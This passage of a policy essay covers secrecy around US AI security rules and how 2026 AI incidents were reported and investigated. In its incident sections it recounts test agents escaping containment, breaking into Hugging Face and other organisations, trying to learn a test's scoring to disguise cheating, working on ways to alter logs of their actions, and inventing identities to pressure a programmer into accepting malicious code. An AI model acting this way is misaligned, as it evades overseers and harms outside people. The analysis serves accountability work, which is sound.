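Officials may have classified it in between. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 general order on classification, allows this even after someone has requested a record, as long as the government has not already made the information public and a senior official directs the decision. That would be legal, but a judge would want to know who made the decision, when, and what had changed since August.

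It may also be that only a few passages are classified, such as a sentence that reveals the NSA's threshold, and that the official was talking about the rest. Exemption 1 would then justify blacking out those passages but not withholding all seven pages. ONCD could reply that harmless details become sensitive when combined, an argument the 2009 order allows. That argument is more convincing for a list of partners than for instructions on how a company should deal with the government.

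Protect Democracy had argued in September that Executive Order 14409 classified only the benchmarking, and that officials had shown the framework to private companies. The second point supports its case but doesn't settle it, because people outside government can read classified documents if they hold clearances and need the information, and Anthropic had a top-secret facility clearance. But it seems unlikely that everyone at the August 4 briefing held a clearance, since several smaller companies attended. If officials gave those companies an unclassified version, it should probably have appeared in the index, which lists only one framework document. The 28 messages raise a similar problem, because officials are not supposed to send classified information by ordinary email.

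The official's anonymous remark will not settle the case, because courts treat a secret as already disclosed only if the government has officially published the same specific information, and the remark concerned only the document's status. But it is decent evidence of how the White House regarded the framework in August. A judge could resolve much of this by requiring a sworn statement about the classification and then reading the seven pages in private. Courts are more willing to review documents privately when there are few pages.

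If the judge rejected Exemption 1, ONCD could still keep the framework secret if either of its other two exemptions applied. Its Exemption 3 claim looks weak because it relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects details of threats and defences that companies share with the government. A bank's report of an attack fits that description much better than rules that officials wrote for AI companies. In a 2025 surveillance case that the Department of Justice summarised, which involved a different law, the court's main question under both Exemption 1 and Exemption 3 was whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods.

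Exemption 5 covers internal documents, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that papers outside parties send an agency to advance their own interests are not internal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and the final text is supposed to set terms between the government and companies like them, so it is hard to see how the framework counts as an internal document.

ONCD also cited the presidential communications privilege, which is broader because it can cover an entire document, including a final one. In *Council on American-Islamic Relations*, the Department of Homeland Security used it to withhold an entire report that a 2017 executive order had required. But in 2013, a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely. Officials have shown the framework even to people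 outside the government.

ONCD probably has its strongest case for withholding the draft order, since Exemption 5 is meant to protect drafts and legal advice. Its case for withholding the partners' names is also reasonable, if the names really come from the laboratories' confidential customer lists. Withholding the framework is the hardest to justify, but Protect Democracy could still lose because judges defer heavily to the government on classification.

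### The EPA's impact assessments

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not mention national security when it refused to release a different kind of AI assessment. On March 5, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), which supports government whistleblowers, and the Free Information Group requested records about the EPA's use of AI in assessing chemicals, including the screening tools it used for seven of them. According to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026), the only relevant records the agency found were its 2025 inventory of AI uses and its "final" impact assessments for high-impact AI tools, and it withheld the assessments as part of its deliberations.

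The White House budget office requires agencies to complete these assessments before they start using a high-impact tool, which it defines as one whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's health, safety or rights. For example, an error in a tool that screens chemicals could lead the EPA to miss a danger to people who drink contaminated water.

The EPA could argue that an assessment is advice to whoever decides whether to use the tool, and so comes before the decision. That argument weakens once the agency has approved the tool because of the assessment. The deliberative privilege also mainly protects opinions and recommendations, so the agency should normally separate and release facts such as test results and error rates.

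The two groups appealed within the agency in September. Their account comes from a press release and gives only one side, but the agency's reported reasons are much weaker than ONCD's. Publishing the error rate of a chemical-screening tool would not help a hacker break into a system. The agency also told the groups that it had no records in 13 other categories, including general rules for using AI. If that is accurate, the lack of rules is a bigger concern than the secrecy of the assessments.

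### What secrecy protects

Secrecy is much easier to justify for the list of trusted partners. Suppose a published list named 40 banks, utilities and software companies that have an unreleased model capable of breaking into well-defended systems. A foreign intelligence service could try to steal the model from whichever had the worst security. It could also see which banks were missing, and might guess that they had not yet fixed the flaws the model can find.

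Intelligence sources need even more protection. If officials restrict a model because they have intercepted messages from a Chinese hacking group, even a vague public summary may reveal to the group that someone is reading its messages. The group would switch to another channel, and officials would learn nothing the next time. If the source is a person, disclosure could get them killed.

Companies also have reasons to want confidentiality. They voluntarily give the government unreleased models, test results and launch dates, all of which would interest competitors and investors. Protect Democracy notes that two leading developers are reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes such information more valuable. A developer that can't trust the government to keep it confidential may stop taking part, which would leave officials with less evidence. Mistaken disclosure is also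 permanent, since a court can release a withheld document later but can't make a published bypass secret again.

These grounds for secrecy protect particular facts, such as a customer's name, an intercepted message or the wording of a bypass. They give officials little reason to hide the rules they follow. The demands for the framework's procedure, including how partners qualify, and for a final statement of legal authority are therefore still reasonable, though the lawyers' drafts can stay private.

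The demand for partners' names mostly fails while a model is unreleased. Officials could still publish the number of partners in each industry, then release the names once the model is on general sale, unless a partner has another good reason for confidentiality. In the meantime, someone outside the agencies involved should read the full list. Protect Democracy worries that companies or countries could get early access through favouritism. Allen (2026) adds in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. Judge Lin's ruling partly supports that worry.

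### The precedent of secret software flaws

The American government has already had to decide how much to publish about a secret security process. When the NSA discovers a flaw in a popular web browser, it can tell the maker so the flaw gets fixed, or say nothing and use the flaw for spying. Several agencies make this choice together under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials wrote down the rules in 2010 but kept them secret.

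In April 2014 Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. The agency denied this. The White House responded with a blog post listing some questions officials ask before keeping a flaw secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation requested the actual rules and sued for them that July. It received a redacted copy in September 2015 and a fuller one in January 2016.

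In November 2017, the Trump White House published an unclassified charter for the process, partly because of the lawsuit and partly because of the WannaCry attack that May. WannaCry had disrupted British hospitals and many other organisations by using a flaw that the NSA had exploited in secret until someone leaked its tools. The attack put officials under pressure to explain how they decided which flaws to keep secret.

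The charter publicly named the ten departments and agencies on the review board and disclosed that the NSA provides the board's secretariat. It also set out what the board weighs, including how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence. When the board decides to disclose a flaw, officials should tell the maker within seven business days if possible. Each year, the board reconsiders every flaw it has kept secret. The charter also revealed gaps in the process, such as agreements with foreign partners or private sellers that can keep a flaw out of normal review.

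Congress then passed a law in December 2019 that requires annual figures, and in 2025 the journalist Kim Zetter reported the first public ones. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that it had reviewed and kept secret in earlier years. It didn't publish how many it was still keeping secret, so outsiders can't calculate the share it discloses.

The individual flaws stayed secret throughout, and there is no public sign that the charter helped attackers. This is a good precedent for publishing the AI framework, since the NSA has a central role in both processes and both must balance security against companies' interests. It is a weaker precedent for publishing the AI threshold, because the charter lists considerations but no numerical limit, so it is not evidence of what happens when a government reveals one.

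The precedent is also discouraging because the charter took three years and four months to appear after the lawsuit began. At that pace, Protect Democracy would get a full set of rules around the start of 2030, which would probably be too late for them to be of much practical use.

### Checking evidence that stays secret

The public cannot tell from published rules whether officials had good evidence in a particular case. People who can read that evidence have to check it for everyone else, and there are several ways to arrange this.

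The simplest way to report on classified evidence is an unclassified summary with a classified annex, which the senators requested in their August letter (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). But the agency under scrutiny writes the summary. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 provides a useful standard for such summaries. In American criminal cases, it lets prosecutors replace secret evidence with a summary only if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence.

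An equivalent standard for AI would require a summary detailed enough for the developer to challenge. For example, the summary could state that the model, with its filter bypassed, broke into a fully updated server in four of ten attempts, because the developer could try to repeat that test. Stating only that "the model poses an unacceptable risk" would not be enough. Someone who has read both versions should also confirm that the summary is fair, since the withheld part can change a reader's assessment, as METR found with Anthropic's monitoring.

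Outside scientists with security clearances could review classified evidence on AI risk. The American government has used a group of academics called JASON for such work since 1960. In 2006 JASON reviewed the weapons laboratories' research, most of it classified, on how plutonium ages inside nuclear warheads. It concluded that most types of warhead core would last at least 100 years, roughly double earlier estimates. The government published JASON's short unclassified summary without revealing the warhead designs, and members of Congress used it to question plans for a large new factory.

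A similar panel could rerun the NSA's benchmark on a few models and publish whether the results support the threshold. It would have to exist before a crisis, since clearances often take months. It would also need secure funding. In 2019 the Defense Department ended its contract with JASON, which survived because the nuclear weapons agency took over the contract. Officials can also revoke a scientist's clearance, and they review what cleared people want to publish.

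Congressional committees are harder for an agency to dismiss. The intelligence committees routinely receive classified information, and a committee's majority can issue subpoenas. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry into the CIA's treatment of prisoners, staff went through more than six million pages, and in 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages that contradicted much of what the CIA had told the public. The inquiry took more than five years, during which CIA employees improperly searched computer files that the committee's staff were using. Few committees could examine every disputed AI model this thoroughly, and most would need to borrow technical experts.

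Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government departments, with a legal right to see most of their department's records. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general examined the FBI's secret applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions, and the judges who approved the wiretaps had caught none of them. The judges had heard only the government's side, and outsiders have likewise heard mostly one side about the classified evidence on AI models.

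The Commerce Department, the Treasury and the NSA all have inspectors general, but the Executive Office of the President, which includes ONCD, does not, so no inspector general can investigate how ONCD handled the framework. The heads of the Treasury and Defense departments can also stop some investigations on national-security grounds, but they have to tell Congress. Inspectors general are not fully protected from the president, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

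Leicht, in *Locked Down*, agrees that AI's security risks are real but worries that secrecy reinforces itself. Once the evidence is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make the decisions, and outsiders cannot prove otherwise. Leicht would rather build up independent evaluators until they are better at testing models than the NSA. These evaluators could test for themselves what a model can do, but that would not help anyone check a claim that a Chinese group was about to obtain it.

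Delayed release works for information that loses its sensitivity. The Federal Reserve publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years, so officials can speak freely but know that historians will read what they said. Classified records usually have a limit of 25 years, with many exceptions, and that is far too long for AI models. Officials could instead tie release to an event, publishing a method of bypassing a model's safeguards once developers have blocked it, and a test result once the model is no longer in use. Passages that could expose intelligence sources would have to stay out, since those sources may need protection for decades.

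The evidence behind the June order could go through most of these steps now that both models are available again. The Commerce Department's inspector general could read Amazon's paper, any reports from other companies and any intelligence about China, and ask cleared scientists to repeat the tests. A public report could then state whether the bypass unlocked Mythos's abilities, without printing the prompts or identifying a source.

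## Reporting and investigating AI incidents

The government holds most of the evidence behind the June order. When an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers during a developer's test, the developer has most of the evidence, including records of what the agent did and who decided to keep the test running. Several such cases became public in the summer of 2026, and outsiders learned most of the details from the companies and laboratories that ran the tests.

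### The incidents of summer 2026

In July OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with their usual safeguards reduced. One was a research prototype that it never meant to release. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It traced the attack to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

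Anthropic responded by searching the records of its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, it disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. The models were doing exercises built by Irregular, a testing company, and both companies wrongly believed that the exercises had no internet connection. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January.

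Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a test that began on July 25. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code. The institute knew of no real-world harm but called the matter "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action", as Out-Law News reported.

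Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

| Case | Who found it | Who investigated | When the public learned | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced the attack to its models | Both companies and the security firm CrowdStrike; METR and Redwood Research examined part of it | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21; long reports on August 26 | Full logs, the prompt, most of the models' written reasoning |
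| Anthropic's four intrusions | Anthropic, searching old test records | Anthropic and Irregular; METR under a later agreement | July 30 for three, September 9 for the fourth | Victims' names, most transcripts |
| The British institute's test | The institute's monitoring; a student also spotted the malicious code | The institute | August 4 | At first, the names of the software project and the student |
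| An OpenAI model in Irregular's exercises | Irregular, which told OpenAI on July 29 | Irregular | August 4 | The name of the website |

The first accounts were incomplete and partly wrong. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had been trying to get the answers to the test. A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, so they could pass off their cheating as honest work. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. In September it reported that its models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and admitted that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" in July about what the models believed.

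Both companies had published within days of tracing the incidents, and neither correction suggests bad faith. But a regulator or legislator who read nothing after July would have misunderstood why the models acted as they did.

### Detection and containment

OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the timeline from the company's disclosures. On May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a forbidden message board and accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Another alert on July 5 led to repairs. OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7, and within days the agents were in Hugging Face's systems.

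OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains part of this more forgivingly, saying that the people who led the response on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen signs of it in May. That is plausible in a large company, but it doesn't explain why staff decided to carry on in June despite an alert. They may have had good reasons, but METR's review did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or internal investigation had worked.

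METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This modest step might have prevented the failure that OpenAI describes, because the July team could have looked up what the other team saw in May. The log would fill quickly, since METR's pilot study in the spring already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions.

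Anthropic took even longer to notice its intrusions, about three months for the April incidents and seven for the January one. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed some that also had internet access, including the fourth intrusion. The company found those runs in August while collecting transcripts to show METR, so the prospect of an outside review improved detection before the reviewers had read anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

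The British institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23, the day it first saw signs of trouble. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19, but according to Nguyen and colleagues it did not shut down the research models until July 23, and it found a last copy still running on July 29. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had launched tens of thousands of agents, while the institute had 122 runs to check.

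Advocacy groups ask for little at this step beyond a later review of whether the safeguards were adequate. Under federal advice from October, companies should strengthen containment before they resume testing. OpenAI tried this in early July, but the agents were back on the internet by July 8. A more useful rule would also require someone outside the testing team to check that the containment works before the test restarts.

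### Telling the victims

Hugging Face detected its own intruder, but most of the other victims did not detect theirs. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed anything. A small company may therefore depend entirely on the developer to learn that someone has its passwords.

Anthropic identified the first three intrusions on July 24 and notified the organisations on July 27. OpenAI told the owners of other services where its models had used exposed credentials. According to a separate notice by OpenAI (2026), the British institute found its problem on July 28 but did not tell OpenAI until August 3, the day before both published. A six-day delay is long if a developer is still running the same model elsewhere.

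The institute's first report did not name the software project that the agent had targeted or the student in Texas who had warned the project's maintainer. Reuters later identified both, as SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* recounts. It was reasonable to withhold the student's name, but the institute could have mentioned the student's role without it. That role matters to anyone judging the institute's controls, because an alert stranger helped keep the harm small.

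Victims also need practical help investigating attacks. According to the August letter from five members of the U.S. Senate, Hugging Face had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because American frontier models refused its requests. Their safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users. A developer could offer such access on the day it notifies a victim.

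California's AI law requires a developer to report certain incidents to the state, but not to the victim. Older data-breach laws may require notice when someone takes personal information, but an AI agent can do a lot of damage without accessing any.

### Reports to government

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who reads it | Is it published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No, but the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
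| New York, from January 2027 | The same definition | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The law doesn't require publication of individual reports |
| EU, for the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | There is no general duty to publish |

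The deadlines attract most of the attention, but the triggers matter more. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the Hugging Face attack under the state laws. California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of critical safety incident in identical terms. Three of them require actual harm, from bodily injury up to a full catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth could apply. It has three parts:

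1. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
3. It does so in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

In July the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report at the end of August showed that the agents had worked on ways to alter the records of their actions, so the first part looks much easier to satisfy now than when OpenAI had to decide. The second is also arguable, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not deception. The third remains doubtful, because the attack was a long way from a catastrophe.

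This sequence supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint that officials need a report to find out whether an incident was deceptive or dangerous, but the law makes reporting depend on the developer already knowing this. The other cases fit the definition even less well. Anthropic says its models did not try to conceal their actions. The agent in the British test deceived a programmer on an outside project, not the model's developer. California may have had no right to a report on any of these incidents.

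The EU's rules are better suited to such incidents. Signatories to the Code of Practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. They are then expected to provide updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI has signed the Code. But the prototype that did most of the damage was never on the market, and it is unclear how far the EU's reporting duties apply to a model that exists only inside an American laboratory. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU can share incident reports with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so American officials might learn about an American company's accident from the EU.

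Shorter deadlines would have made no difference to OpenAI, which went public a day after making the connection. The delay came earlier, while OpenAI did not know that its models were inside another company's systems. All of these deadlines run from the moment the company finds out, so a developer that misses an incident because of poor monitoring does not breach them. A legal duty to monitor internal tests would do more than cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

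Arnold and Llerena would broaden the reporting requirement to cover events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or expose security failures, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The requirement would also apply to models that companies use only internally. Companies would file a short first notice and provide details once they have dealt with the emergency. Arnold and Llerena also want the agency to have the power to ask questions, because current laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

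A trigger this broad could overwhelm a small state office with reports of agents probing the boundaries of their test environments. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies aggregate minor events and report them periodically. Officials would then see the trend, which may be more informative than any single report, and reserve their staff for the few cases in which an agent reached someone else's property.

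### Who asked for an investigation

Requests for an inquiry began within days. By July 24 OpenAI faced public calls for more detail (Forlini, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). On July 30 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent President Trump a letter in which 15 signatories asked the administration to investigate "with the support of independent auditors". They wanted investigators to establish how the breach happened, whether safeguards and reporting had been adequate, and how to prevent another breach. One signatory runs FAR.AI, which could plausibly be hired for such work, but most of the others do not stand to gain in this way.

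A day later, dozens of organisations and several academics signed Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). The signatories included climate and voting-rights groups as well as AI organisations. They asked Congress to "immediately open a Congressional investigation into the incident" and to consider whether frontier models need stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight. They also wanted the states to keep their power to set stricter rules.

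In a letter published by his office, Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, noted that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs and called for hearings and a full investigation. OpenAI replied on August 31 by pointing to its presentation, its blog post and the published reports. In a second letter, Casar called the response "insufficient" because the logs were still missing, according to his office.

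METR wants independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, investigations of the worst AI incidents. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, the developer would also train versions of the model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts.

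### The review that OpenAI allowed

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, got part of this access. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited the team back twice when they needed more data. The team received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full written reasoning. METR took no fee, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

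OpenAI chose the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and the reviewers spent nearly all their effort on the last week. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the review. METR reported that the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted a removal.

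The result is a good account of what the agents did, and it corrected OpenAI's first explanation of why they did it. But it cannot establish whether OpenAI's managers acted responsibly. Anthropic's later agreement with METR has more generous terms. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also lets employees share confidential information.

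Nguyen and colleagues would start by asking who loosened the rules, who saw the alerts and who decided to resume. They think that even a better review of the models would be the wrong place to start. In their view, talk of "rogue" or "misaligned" agents helps the company by presenting a series of management decisions as a scientific mystery. They also note that OpenAI has fired three researchers who raised alarms about its internal processes.

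They are right that somebody should examine those decisions, and so far the public has only OpenAI's version. They go too far in saying that there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable, since the agents got around OpenAI's repairs almost at once, though OpenAI could still have called off the tests. The two kinds of inquiry lead to different remedies. If a manager ignored an alert, OpenAI needs better management, but if ordinary training methods produced agents that conspire to cheat, every developer using those methods needs to know.

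### Accident boards as a model

According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Arnold and Llerena wrote in The Guardian in September that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in experts such as METR.

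Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board is independent of the Transportation Department, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It can issue subpoenas, and operators must preserve wreckage and records. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or order a company to do anything.

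The National Transportation Safety Board lets the manufacturer and the airline contribute technical staff, because they know the aircraft best, but it keeps control of the investigation and the conclusions. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the board published a preliminary report about a month later, which found that bolts were missing, and reached its final conclusions in June 2025. Investigators of AI incidents could likewise publish early facts for people who need to act, and later a fuller explanation for those who write the rules.

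The NTSB still holds public meetings, including one on two fatal crashes in which drivers were using Ford's hands-free system, according to an NTSB statement. In October 2026 it called for stronger safety standards for uncrewed vessels. So it already investigates automated machines, though it would need very different staff to investigate a language model. Its independence is also limited. In May 2025, President Trump removed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term ended.

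The Cyber Safety Review Board was closer in subject but much weaker. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 to study major cyber incidents, and officials set it up within the Department of Homeland Security the following year. Its members came from government and technology and security companies, so conflicts of interest were hard to avoid. It had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it published a severe report that blamed a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service on a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft.

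In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The administration did not need Congress's approval because an executive order had created the board. A board for AI incidents would need a statute, a budget and fixed terms for its members to last longer, though the Brown case suggests that fixed terms may not be enough.

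An AI board would also face problems that aviation investigators do not. The records of the Hugging Face attack were so long that METR had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. OpenAI has locked away the prototype responsible. This preserves the evidence, but it also means that only OpenAI can run the model. An investigator would need legal authority to have the model run again in a secure setting, and enough computing power to repeat the experiment.

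Arnold and Llerena propose limits to make such a body acceptable to developers. An investigation would begin only when clear triggers are met and would cover only the incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority over the others. That priority would appeal to OpenAI, which now has to answer many people at once.

### Subpoenas, GOLD EAGLE and the courts

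No such board exists, so officials have used the powers they already have. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a Senate subcommittee and state attorneys general, some acting jointly and others, such as Alabama's and Florida's, acting alone. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened the Senate inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". The Senate inquiry is the most open of these routes because a committee can publish whatever it obtains, but a committee can also lose interest.

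CBS News reported in October that the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can compel answers that METR could only request, but it must normally keep the material confidential, and the material is exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. The public may see some of the evidence if the agency sues or announces a settlement. If it closes the case without doing either, the documents will probably stay in its files. The investigation is also limited to whether a company treated consumers unfairly or misled them.

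Alabama has a similar law and asked for much more. The state issued its subpoena over OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight", according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reported that one of the 16 requests was for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. Those employees may be the best witnesses, but their employer's lawyers would also see the list, which might discourage others from raising concerns. The state could have asked for the concerns before asking for the names.

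GOLD EAGLE, the White House's clearinghouse for software flaws, covers only part of an incident. OpenAI's models discovered previously unknown flaws in another company's product, and OpenAI reported them directly to the vendor. A clearinghouse could also warn the product's other users, but its job doesn't include explaining why the agents were looking for flaws or who let them continue.

Sending evidence through GOLD EAGLE may make it harder to obtain from the government, because the 2015 information-sharing law exempts what companies share from public records requests. But the company's own copies can still be subpoenaed, and the flaw itself usually becomes public after the vendor fixes it.

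Private lawsuits are the last route. On November 12 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. The plaintiffs want to stop the companies from developing advanced AI systems that spread the means for bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). A court may well be reluctant to halt a line of research at five companies.

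The suit could still produce evidence even if it fails. If it survives the companies' likely attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Judges often let companies mark such material confidential, and a settlement can keep it that way, but documents the parties rely on in open court are harder to keep secret. This could take years, and the models involved will be obsolete by then, but how managers responded to an alert may still be relevant.

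### Publicity, unrepaired flaws and lawsuits

Companies may report less if every report leads to headlines and subpoenas. This worry affected METR's August report. In a footnote, METR wrote that the fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. METR's candour is welcome, but its admission is also a good reason to have investigators who do not need a developer's invitation.

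The summer's events are partial evidence against this. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed publicly, and it urged other laboratories to search theirs. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might still not have found four intrusions. But disclosure looked responsible at the time, and a competitor had already taken most of the criticism, so this case may not reliably show how a company behaves when it is the first or only one to disclose.

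In aviation, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others since 1976, removed the names and published the lessons. The regulator generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar system for AI could keep the first report confidential when an agent misbehaves inside a test, and require a public account when the agent reaches somebody else's systems.

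A detailed report can also help the next attacker if the flaws are still open. Security researchers already handle this by telling the maker privately, giving it a fixed period to repair the flaw, often 90 days, and then publishing. Hugging Face released a technical account with lines of code about four weeks before OpenAI published its own, which contained no code. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had entered, and promised to work on releasing them. Repairing flaws and protecting affected organisations are good reasons to delay publishing technical details, but they don't explain why OpenAI left the prompt out of its report, or why outsiders still know so little about the decision to carry on in June.

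Lawyers also object, with reason, that anything a company writes about its own mistakes may be used in court. In 2020 a federal judge ordered Capital One to give an outside firm's report on its data breach to customers who were suing the bank. A company that expects this may ask its investigators for a shorter report, or for none.

Congress barred the use of the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of transport accidents in lawsuits for damages, but both sides can still use the underlying facts. The victims must prove their own case, and the company cannot use the pending lawsuit as a reason to keep the facts from investigators. The same rule would suit AI incidents. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI and use the logs as evidence, and OpenAI's engineers could tell an investigator what went wrong, knowing that Hugging Face could not use the investigator's conclusions about cause in court.
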